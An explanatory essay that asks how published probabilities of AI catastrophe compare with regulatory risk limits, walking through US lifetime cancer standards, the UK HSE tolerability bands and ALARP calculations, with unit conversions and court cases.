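# AI catastrophe risk judged by regulatory risk limits

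## Kinds of risk limit and the units they use

Regulators of chemicals, industrial sites and nuclear plants have long set numerical limits on the risk of death. A typical limit specifies a harm, a probability and a period, such as a one in a million chance per year of dying because of a nearby chemical works, or one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The regulator compares an estimate of the risk with the limit to help decide whether an activity may continue unchanged, must become safer, or must stop. Similar limits now cover dams, bridges, airliners and rocket launches.

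Forecasters and researchers have published probabilities of AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. These probabilities have mostly not been compared with regulatory risk limits. The comparison raises the question of whether regulators would ignore, tolerate or forbid the risk of AI catastrophe if they treated it like the risk from a carcinogen, a chemical site or a reactor.

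Whether the risk of AI catastrophe exceeds regulatory limits matters because some critics call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging, an argument that lets a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dictate action. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger asks Pascal for a wallet worth one happy day and promises to repay it by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in 10 quadrillion, which gives an expected return of 100 happy days. Because he is committed to maximising expected value, he hands the wallet over. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen applies the label to predictions of AI doom, which he considers rank speculation. The writer Cory Doctorow prefers the older parallel with Pascal's wager,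 the case for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). Regulators already have public cut-offs for setting small risks aside. If AI catastrophe falls below them, the critics have some precedent for their view, though it might not justify neglecting the risk. A risk above the cut-offs would not be tiny by the standards that governments apply to other hazards.

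Comparison with regulatory limits cannot answer one part of the charge, because the limits measure the hazard and not how much difference one person's effort makes. Thornley argues in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) that a high probability of doom is no defence if the person asked to act has almost no chance of averting it.

### Floors, ceilings and the band between them

The simplest scheme sets a single limit on acceptable risk. Fischhoff describes its appeal in *Acceptable Risk*. Technologies below the limit can operate, and riskier ones face closure unless they can comply. Designers get a clear target, and the regulator settles the value questions once, when setting the standard.

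Industrial safety more often uses two lines, which divide risks into three bands. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007) calls this the most common framework. The lower line is the floor, or de minimis level, below which a regulator normally takes no action. The upper line is the ceiling, or tolerability limit, above which the regulator rules out an activity whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases. For the annual risk to one person, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the floor at one in a million and the ceiling for members of the public at one in 10,000.

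An activity whose risk falls between the lines may go ahead, but its operator has to keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain. British regulators call this standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and it is why they call such risks tolerable rather than acceptable. In HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is", whereas tolerating it means living with it for some benefit, keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. If AI risk were judged tolerable, developers would therefore still have a continuing duty to spend money on safety.

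### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance, per year or per lifetime, that a given person dies from a hazard. Societal risk is the expected frequency of events in which a hazard kills many people at once. The same hazard can pose a very low individual risk and a very high societal risk.

The risk of a major air crash is negligible for each person but close to the limit for the country. HSE put the chance of an aircraft accident killing 500 or more people in Great Britain at about 1 in 1,000 per year, a figure scaled down from very limited world experience. If the 500 deaths are spread evenly over some 56 million people, each person's risk is about 1 in 110 million per year, though frequent flyers bear more. That average is roughly a tenth of the risk of death by lightning and less than a hundredth of HSE's floor. Yet HSE also suggested that 1 in 1,000 per year is about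 the highest frequency of a major disaster that society will tolerate, even where it has little choice about the hazard.

The number of people exposed accounts for much of the difference. Lewis compares two sites that pose equal risks to anyone standing at a given distance; the site with more neighbours has the larger societal risk. Another factor is aversion to disasters. HSE observed that people take one event that kills many people more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident causes disruption and raises questions about who was responsible. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives the example of a railway disaster, where the public may refuse to accept the total toll even though the average risk to any one person is low.

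A hazard can also pose a high risk to some individuals while adding few cases across the population. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, US regulators have tolerated lifetime cancer risks from benzene as high as 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed individuals, where the number of extra cancers in the whole population was insignificant.

### Two conversions

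Risk limits from different fields rarely use the same unit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* compiles dozens of them. Its author thinks many people are too comfortable with the prospect of human extinction. The table lists a few of the limits alongside HSE's floor.

| Hazard | Limit | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air pollutants, US general public | 1 in a million | per person, per lifetime |
| Industrial hazards, HSE floor | 1 in a million | per person, per year |
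| Rocket launches, US public | 1 in a million | per launch, for the most endangered person |
| Reactor core damage, US | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor, per year |
| Bridge failure, US | 2.3 in 10,000 | per bridge, over a 75-year life |
| Catastrophic airliner failure, US | 1 in a billion | per flight-hour |

"One in a million" appears three times and means something different each time. Two formulas can convert most such figures, and most AI forecasts, to common units.

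The first turns a probability over a long period into a yearly rate. Suppose an event has a constant rate *r* per year. The chance of getting through *T* years without it is e^(−*rT*), so the probability *P* that it happens at least once is 1 − e^(−*rT*). Solving for the rate gives:

*r* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

When *P* is small, the formula gives almost the same result as dividing *P* by *T*. Both methods convert the bridge limit of 2.3 in 10,000 over 75 years to about 3 in a million per year. The results differ more when *P* is large, as it is in some AI forecasts. For a 50% chance over 50 years, the formula gives a rate of about 1.4% per year, while division gives 1%. The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, which few people believe of AI, so its result is best read as an average over the period.

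The other formula links the two kinds of risk:

individual risk = event frequency × share of people killed

This is the calculation behind the air-crash figure above, and it assumes that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. The individual risk from the crash is so small because the share killed is only about 1 in 110,000. An AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by definition, so the risk to each person is always more than a tenth of the event's frequency, and equals it if everyone dies. A catastrophe with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and a toll of 20% would give each person a risk of 1 in 50,000 per year. The gap between individual and societal risk is therefore much smaller than for an air crash, so even a limit designed to protect one person is a meaningful test for AI.

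### Per lifetime or per year

The commonest mistake with these numbers concerns the period. US cancer regulation made one in a million per lifetime famous. HSE's floor is one in a million per year. Over a 70-year life, the American figure converts to:

−ln(1 − 0.000001) / 70 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year

A lifetime limit of 10⁻⁶ is about 1 in 70 million per year, which is about 70 times stricter than the British floor of 10⁻⁶ per year. People often confuse the two because they share a name. In *What does it mean when the risk assessment says 4.73 × 10⁻⁵?*, an article for public health officials, Langley warns that anyone who quotes a limit of 10⁻⁶ needs to say whether it is per year or per lifetime.

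A smaller mismatch, which the engineer Jack Devanney notes in *Radiation harm models don't know safe*, is that the British figure refers to deaths and the American one to cases of cancer, not all of which are fatal. If half of those cases are fatal, as he assumes, the lifetime standard allows about 7 deaths per billion people per year, and the gap doubles to a factor of about 140.

Some specialists think the lifetime figure is too strict to be workable. A contributor to the Cato Institute's *What to Do about "Unknown Risks"* makes the same conversion to 1 in 70 million per year, calls the figure "far too low" and doubts that regulators can apply it consistently. For comparison, *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) puts the chance of an aeroplane landing on one's head at four in a million.

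The choice between the two periods can change whether the risk from AI falls above or below a limit. A 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction over a century, far lower than most people who work on the problem would give, converts to 1 in 10 million per year for each person alive. That is one tenth of the British floor and seven times the American one.

Any small risk can be sliced this way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay that defends acting on risks of one in a million or more, estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. A person could ignore that risk, but at one such crossing a day for 70 years, the same estimate implies a nearly one in five chance of serious injury. The essay concludes that a risk deserves attention if at least one reasonable way of slicing it puts it at one in a million or more.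 This test is looser than any regulator's floor.

### Per site or per industry

Readers can also misjudge a limit by mistaking what it covers. HSE's main limit on multiple-death accidents applies to "a single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. An accident that kills 50 or more people should happen at such a site no more than once in 5,000 years. But a country with 100 sites, each exactly at the limit, can expect one every 50 years, and the limit does not cap the number of sites.

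A company can avoid the problem by starting from the total. Lewis imagines a firm that could not survive accidents with ten or more deaths if they came more often than once a decade. It has 30 facilities, so it allows each one such accident in 300 years. A national regulator seldom knows how many facilities will share the total. HSE recognised that the risk from the "whole family of plants" was what mattered to the public, and in 1988 it proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for an entire programme of modern nuclear reactors. By the 1992 revision it had concluded that nobody could say how many reactors a future programme should contain, or how safe their designs would be, so it set a limit for each plant instead.

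It is unclear whether the AI equivalent of a plant is one model, one company or every developer in the world. Most published forecasts cover all developers, while most regulatory limits are written for something closer to a single model.

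## The one-in-a-million lifetime cancer standard

The best-known American risk limit is a one-in-a-million extra chance of developing cancer from lifetime exposure to a substance. US agencies have applied it, or a range that starts from it, to pesticide residues, cattle drugs, industrial air pollution and hazardous waste sites. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, puts the chance of cancer from all causes at one in three, so lifetime exposure at the limit would raise a person's risk from about 33.3333% to 33.3334%.

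### From one in 100 million to one in a million

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to the food safety law, barring the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The next year, shortly before Thanksgiving, officials found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries, and the health secretary advised people not to buy them. According to Kelly, the resulting panic nearly ruined the cranberry industry and led the secretary's department to ask the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the institute, took on the job.

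Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, pointed out that no experiment could prove a carcinogen perfectly safe. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because at that risk one such test in a hundred would find no tumours. Proving directly that the risk was below one in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. They proposed instead to choose a risk low enough to count as "virtual safety", such as one in 100 million, and to estimate the matching dose from a test of ordinary size. When asked where the number came from, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The paper itself called such definitions arbitrary and expected others to use different ones.

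FDA needed a number of this kind because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic drug that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. The Department of Justice's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) recounts that in 1962 Congress exempted such drugs from the Delaney Clause on condition that approved tests found no residue in the meat. FDA then had to decide how sensitive the tests should be, because an insensitive test would miss dangerous residues and a sensitive enough one might leave no drug eligible. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* argues that the agency could not responsibly avoid this question, since Congress presumably meant the exception to be usable.

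FDA raised the level of risk it would accept between 1973 and 1977, as the notices quoted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* show. It first proposed Mantel and Bryan's one in 100 million, which it too described as arbitrary, then moved to one in a million in the final rule of 1977. When it proposed the rule again in 1979, it explained that the original level had been "unduly limiting" without much benefit to health. It wanted the highest level that would not significantly raise the risk of cancer, so that useful drugs and additives could stay on the market. Outsiders had suggested levels from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA admitted that it was difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and took the more cautious of the two. Rodricks, an FDA scientist at the time, credits the idea to the agency's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt,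 in a memoir quoted in *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*.

One in a million therefore entered federal regulation as a specification for laboratory tests. It still had that role in August 2026, under FDA's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). FDA calculates the concentration of residue that would give test animals a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The manufacturer must supply a test that can detect that concentration, and the drug passes only if the test detects no residue.

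Kelly's complaint is that other agencies turned this screening level into a definition of acceptable risk. FDA had described the level as "essentially zero", meaning that a risk below it needed no further examination. Kelly compares this to a traffic authority that might count any car moving at under one mile an hour as stopped, because it cannot tell whether the car is quite stationary. In this analogy, agencies that clean up waste sites to one in a million have in effect made one mile an hour the speed limit. In 1991 Kelly telephoned officials at the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), FDA and many other bodies that used or debated the figure. None could document its source, though one had assumed that somebody liked the sound of the phrase.

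Kelly is right that the number has no scientific basis, but how much risk to accept is a question of values, which no study of tumours could settle. FDA chose the number for policy reasons, which it published. Kelly also counts only two public comments on the proposed rules, but FDA's 1979 notice mentions many comments that called the 1973 level too strict. In the same notice, FDA refers openly to an "acceptable risk level". Kelly's charge that the number has been misused is stronger. It began as a level below which officials could stop looking, but some programmes have since used it as a maximum.

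### From the number to a dose

An inspector can apply a risk limit only after someone converts it into an amount of a chemical. The conversion starts with animal tests at doses high enough to cause tumours in a group of manageable size. *Carcinogenic risk of food additive AF-2 banned in Japan* describes a typical case. Researchers fed mice diets containing 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45% of the additive, and 0, 12.1, 44.4 and 58.8% of the animals, respectively, developed growths in the stomach. Even the lowest of the three doses produced a risk about 120,000 times the one-in-a-million level, and the data do not show what happens at lower doses.

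Regulators usually fill the gap with a straight line. They assume that risk is proportional to dose all the way to zero, with no threshold below which the chemical is harmless. Suppose a dose *D* gives tumours to half the animals. On a straight line through zero, the dose for any smaller risk *R* is:

dose = *D* × *R* / 0.5

For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the formula divides *D* by 50,000, which is the rule of thumb in the AF-2 paper. For a risk of one in a million, it divides *D* by 500,000.

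NDMA, a contaminant found in the blood-pressure drug valsartan, makes a convenient worked example. *Estimated Cancer Risks Associated with Nitrosamine Contamination in Commonly Used Medications* gives the slope of the line that California uses, which comes from liver tumours in female rats. Each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day adds 16 to the lifetime risk, a figure that makes sense only for doses far below a milligram. The daily dose for a risk of one in a million in a 70-kilogram adult is then:

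0.000001 / 16 × 70 kg ≈ 0.0000044 mg

That is 4.4 nanograms (billionths of a gram) every day for life. EPA's slope, also based on liver tumours in female rats, is 51 instead of 16, which gives 1.4 nanograms. A contaminated valsartan tablet held about 20,000 nanograms. On the Californian figure, taking one a day for six years would have added a cancer risk of about 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times the standard.

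The method used to extrapolate risk from high doses to low ones can matter more than the level of risk permitted. Mantel and Bryan used a curve on which risk falls faster than dose. For a chemical that caused no tumours in 100 mice, it gave a "safe" dose of 1/8,300 of the dose tested. FDA kept their curve in 1977 when it raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million, which would have raised this dose only about sevenfold, to roughly 1/1,100. Rodricks recalls that later work showed the curve could not be relied on to give an upper limit on the risk at low doses, whereas a straight line could. A straight line from the same 100 mice puts the one-in-a-million dose at 1/45,000. In this example, then, the one-in-a-million standard with a straight line allows a dose about five times lower than Mantel and Bryan's, even though it permits 100 times the risk.

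The straight line is deliberately pessimistic, so a calculated risk of one in a million is an upper limit on the true risk rather than a best guess. The FDA once estimated that saccharin might cause 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but said the real figure was somewhere between zero and 1,200.

### Where judges and Congress drew the line

The Supreme Court considered trivial risks in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a policy of cutting workers' exposure to carcinogens as far as technology allowed. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains that the Court struck down the agency's benzene standard because the agency had not considered whether the actual concentrations posed a significant risk. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens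 illustrated the word "significant" with two examples. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene carried a one in a thousand chance, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

The two examples are a factor of a million apart, but one gives the risk from a single drink and the other the risk from a long exposure. At five drinks a day for 70 years, a risk of one in a billion per drink adds up to about 1 in 8,000, more than 100 times the cancer standard. The justices treated this risk as trivial, but FDA would not have, because it measures risk over a lifetime.

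Agencies have discretion in the wide gap between the two only where Congress allows it. The Delaney Clause allows none, as FDA learned when it tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics. By 1960 Congress had written a version of the clause for colourings, and both dyes caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. FDA judged these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed it could exempt anything below one in a million. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

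In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the risk was small. It noted that a person runs a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer by eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days, or by spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington. Someone would have to be exposed to more than 2,000 chemicals at the one-in-a-million level to run a hundredth of the risk of an average male smoker. The court also accepted that the ban could make people less safe, because a company that cannot use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer may switch to one that is toxic in some other way and twice as dangerous.

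The court still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance". Judges normally presume that an agency may ignore trifles unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", as it had been here. The law required FDA to weigh many factors for every other kind of hazard, but it automatically banned any colouring found to cause cancer. Scientists had asked a House committee to allow approval of minute amounts, and the committee had refused. The court could also see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule. Legislators were alarmed about cancer, thought colourings had little value, and expected FDA to come back to them if the science changed.

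The ruling still has consequences. Red No. 3, a cherry-red food dye, was awaiting a final decision when the court ruled, and FDA ended its use in cosmetics in 1990. In January 2025, after a petition from consumer and health groups, the agency revoked its approval for food and swallowed medicines. High doses had caused tumours in male rats. FDA said the tumours arose through a hormonal process specific to rats and the evidence did not show a danger to people, but under the Delaney Clause the rat tumours were enough to require the revocation. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug makers have until January 2028.

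In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court also read the ban as absolute, this time for pesticide residues in processed food, but Congress changed the law four years later. According to Turner (2011), the Food Quality Protection Act repealed that ban and made one in a million the maximum cancer risk allowed from residues in both raw and processed food.

EPA uses two lifetime cancer risk levels to regulate industrial air pollutants. The Clean Air Act required an "ample margin of safety", and in 1987 the Washington appeals court held that this did not mean zero risk. EPA had to decide which risks were acceptable "in the world in which we live", and it set out a two-step approach in a 1989 rule on benzene. First, it decides whether the risk is acceptable without considering cost. It presumes that the risk is acceptable if the most exposed person has a lifetime cancer risk of no more than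 about 1 in 10,000. That person is assumed to breathe the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years. Second, EPA looks for further reductions, considering cost and feasibility, to bring as many people as possible to one in a million or below. Congress endorsed the approach in 1990 and told EPA to revisit its standards for an industry if the most exposed person's risk remained above one in a million.

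Waste-site programmes adopted the same two figures. Kelly notes that EPA's 1990 plan treats one in a million as a "point of departure" and the whole range up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable. Under New Jersey's guidance for waste incinerators, risks below the range were negligible and risks above it were unacceptable. These limits form a floor and a ceiling, as in British industrial safety, but at much lower levels of risk. Spread over 70 years, the American upper figure of 1 in 10,000 is about 1.4 in a million per year, slightly above HSE's floor.

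### What agencies did in 132 cases

Written standards do not show what agencies do when a decision is expensive. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) reviewed the published record of 132 federal decisions about carcinogens. For each decision, they recorded the estimated lifetime risk to the most exposed person before any regulation, the number of people exposed, the expected number of cancer deaths in the whole population, and whether the agency had acted. They accepted the agencies' estimates without reassessing them, because these were the estimates officials had when making the decisions.

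The decisions fell into three groups. Some risks were so high that agencies always acted, some so low that they never did, and in between the outcome depended mainly on cost. In that middle group agencies regulated when a life saved cost less than about $2 million, and otherwise left the substance alone. The boundaries were at different levels for local and national hazards:

| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Small population risk | Whole US population exposed |
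| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies always acted above | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Agencies never acted below | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

In practice, the floor was therefore 100 times lower for a hazard that reached the whole country than for one that reached a few thousand people. When EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, it conceded that the risk to the nearest residents might well have justified a rule, but said the expected number of deaths across the population was too small. The agency had also suggested floors of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for small populations and 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million for large ones.

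Kelly cites the study as evidence that the real federal standard was about 1 in 10,000, but that figure fits only the first column. When everyone was exposed, regulators at least considered the cost of reducing any risk above one in a million.

In the 58 cases where Travis and colleagues could check, the number of people exposed did not by itself predict whether an agency acted. The boundaries moved with expected deaths, which combine the number of people with the risk to each. Almost a third of the estimates of expected deaths came from multiplying the highest individual risk by the population, which overstates the toll. The researchers added 19 decisions about workplaces to better cover small groups at high risk. Nearly all the decisions behind the table date from the Reagan administration. Before 1980, by their account, officials generally agreed on one in a million whatever the population,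 so the higher floor for small groups was a relaxation of the earlier standard.

The floor also did not fall far enough to keep the expected number of cancer cases constant. The smallest population in the study was 9,700 people. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, about one of them would be expected to develop cancer from the exposure. The largest was the whole country, then 230 million people, and at a risk of one in a million each, 230 would. Limiting the national total to one case would have required a floor of about one in 230 million. The study includes no hazard that reached beyond the United States, but nothing in it suggests that regulators would have relaxed the floor for one that did.

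### How many deaths the floor lets pass

The United States now has about 340 million people. If every one of them carried an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, the expected result would be:

340,000,000 × 0.000001 = 340 cancers over about 70 years

That is about five extra cancer cases a year nationwide, though there might be none, since the estimate is an upper limit. If all five were fatal, there would be five deaths a year, and if half were, two or three. At Kelly's rate of one in three, more than 110 million of the same people would develop cancer anyway, so no doctor or statistician could identify the extra cases.

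When officials called the risk insignificant, they had in mind at most a handful of deaths a year in a very large country, scattered and impossible to trace. They treated each person's cancer as a separate event. A single disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million people over the same 70 years would give each person the same risk and the country the same 340 expected deaths, but the deaths would all happen together if they happened at all. The FDA chose the one-in-a-million standard for drug residues in beef, and the reasons it gave in the 1970s do not address that kind of hazard.

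## The UK tolerability bands for the risk to one person

Britain's limits grew out of a debate about nuclear power, which could kill many people in a single accident. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from such stations. HSE later recalled that many experts at the time believed ordinary people could not understand numerical risks or did not want to hear about them. HSE responded to the recommendation with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, and revised it in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it extended the scheme to all the hazards it regulates.

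The scheme has three bands, with a stricter ceiling for the public than for workers:

| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What the operator must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
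| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep up precautions; usually nothing more |

### Where the three numbers came from

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks they already ran. It found that an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group in British industry ordinarily accepted. Coal-face miners, roofers and some offshore oil workers were near that level, and only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE therefore set 1 in 1,000 per year as the most that a substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives, though it admitted that gaps in the statistics made the risks hard to estimate. A worker who faced that risk for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of being killed by the job.

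The limit for the public is less well supported. HSE observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose. It thought the limit for the public should clearly be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, but it did not calculate the factor of ten. The resulting limit, 1 in 10,000 per year, happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It applies to the risk that a single large plant poses to any member of the public.

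Michael Barnes, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because they could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum tolerable risk from a large plant in any industry. The two figures therefore differ partly because of what was technically achievable, and not only because of what people would tolerate.

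HSE based the floor on risks that people know about and ignore. The chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home was about one in a million per year, as was the chance of being electrocuted there. HSE conceded in 1992 that such a risk was "not altogether negligible", but thought it did not change anyone's behaviour so long as the activity brought some benefit and proper precautions were taken.

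In 2001 HSE added a comparison with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. A risk at the floor increases that by one part in 10,000. It adds less than 1% even for girls aged 5 to 14, the safest group in HSE's figures, whose background risk is 1 in 8,696 per year. HSE also pointed out that many activities at this level of risk save lives. For example, electricity kills some people every year, but it also powers lifts and life-support machines and gives homes light and heat. This second argument supports the floor only for hazards that bring similar benefits.

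All three figures describe risks that British people already lived with, mostly from accidents that kill one or a few people at a time. HSE did not derive them from disasters, and it uses a separate limit for accidents that could kill 50 or more people.

### Rights at the top, costs below

HSE's 2001 text distinguishes three tests that regulators use, each with a weakness when used alone. An equity-based test assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and usually leads to a limit on the risk any person may face. It can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic worst cases, which causes needless alarm and expense. A utility-based test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. A technology-based test requires the best available controls whatever they cost. Applied literally, it would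 require furniture factories to be as clean as those that make medicines.

HSE's framework uses all three tests. The equity test governs the top band, where no benefit normally justifies the risk. HSE wrote in 1992 that operators must meet such basic standards "even if to do so would put the employer out of business". The utility test is the main test in the two lower bands. The technology test supplements the others in every band, because HSE expects every operator to follow recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk.

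The order of the tests matters for any activity with large benefits. Suppose a factory makes a drug that saves 100 lives a year, but exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death. A simple count of lives would favour leaving the factory as it is, but under HSE's framework it must make the neighbour safer or close, unless there are exceptional reasons to let it continue. Likewise, an AI developer whose system posed a risk above the ceiling could not normally justify that risk by the good that AI will do, a defence that applies to risks in the middle band.

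HSE has few examples of outright bans on this ground. One is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that Britain banned in 1967 because it was very difficult to contain and its effects were severe.

### How ALARP works

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same duty as ALARP. The courts had already settled how to read such words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer may leave out a precaution only if it proves that the sacrifice required, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is only slightly greater than the benefit.

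HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for chemical sites that has since been withdrawn, reduced the test to two questions for an operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also from HSE, sets out the fuller procedure that inspectors of hazardous installations use to judge an operator's case.

The operator begins with recognised good practice, which is compulsory. If good practice deals fully with the hazard, no calculation is needed, because whoever established the practice has already weighed costs against risks. Otherwise the operator lists every further measure that could reduce the risk and estimates each one's cost and the number of deaths it would prevent. The operator subtracts any savings, such as less damage to the plant, from the cost, but does not take into account whether it can afford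 the measure.

Dividing the cost by the number of deaths prevented gives the cost of preventing one fatality. The inspector compares this with a standard figure called the value of preventing a fatality. HSE put that value at about £1 million in 2001, or twice that for deaths from cancer. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk and does not put a price on anyone's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

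The proportion factor is the cost of preventing a fatality divided by this value. A measure with a factor of 3 costs three times the value placed on the deaths it prevents. HSE has never defined exactly when the disproportion becomes gross, but its inspectors use a sliding scale. Close to the floor, the operator must adopt any measure with a factor of 1 or less, and possibly 2 or less. At the ceiling, the operator can refuse a measure only if its factor is at least 10. In between, inspectors use their judgement. The operator must adopt every measure that passes this test, not just the cheapest.

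Suppose that 50 people live beside a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of dying because of it, which is exactly at the ceiling. A new valve would reduce the risk to 6 in 100,000. It costs £120,000 and lasts 20 years. Leaving aside any adjustment for the timing of costs and benefits, the sum is:

deaths prevented = 50 × 0.00004 × 20 = 0.04

cost of preventing a fatality = £120,000 / 0.04 = £3 million

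proportion factor = £3 million / £1 million = 3

Because the plant is at the ceiling, a factor of 3 is not grossly disproportionate, so the operator must buy the valve. The operator could refuse only if the valve cost at least £400,000, which would raise the factor to 10 or more.

If the neighbours' risk were only 2 in a million and the same valve would halve it, the valve would prevent 0.001 deaths in 20 years. The proportion factor would rise to 120, so the operator could refuse to install it. But if 5 million people were exposed instead of 50, halving the same risk would prevent 100 deaths. The valve would then be well worth its cost, and even a £100 million precaution with the same effect would have a factor of only 1.

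The number of people exposed doesn't affect the boundaries between the bands, but it does affect the ALARP calculation. For a hazard that threatened all 8 billion people alive, cutting the yearly risk to each person by one in a million would be worth £8 billion a year at HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death. The legal duty also continues below the floor. In 1992 HSE wrote that regulators need not ask for further improvements there. In 2001 it wrote that it would not usually ask for more, but that operators must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

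The calculation depends on accident estimates, which HSE warns inspectors may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If accidents at the first plant were ten times rarer than estimated, the valve's factor would be 30 instead of 3. Under HSE's rule, inspectors apply the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure on cost. They then expect operators to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face.

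### Four qualifications

HSE attached several conditions to the numbers in 2001, and they affect how far anyone can carry the limits over to a new hazard.

It called the boundaries "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and regulators may adapt them to public concerns or preferences. HSE uses stricter figures when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. In most cases it advises against a significant development if the risk of death exceeds 10 in a million per year, a tenth of the usual ceiling for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs little, whereas making an existing plant safer may be very expensive.

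HSE also admitted that the ceilings "rarely bite". It had derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. All three were less than a tenth of the ceiling for workers, so an activity that only narrowly meets a ceiling is unusually dangerous. Hazards dangerous enough to approach a ceiling also usually alarm the public, and HSE found that this concern often played a far greater part than the level of individual risk in deciding whether a risk was unacceptable.

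Public concern also matters at the bottom of the scale. HSE treats a hazard that raises societal concern as significant even if the risk is extremely low or negligible compared with the background risk. In the late 1990s, gas in British homes killed about 1 person in 1.5 million per year, a risk below the floor. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities, even though few people had died in such activities before.

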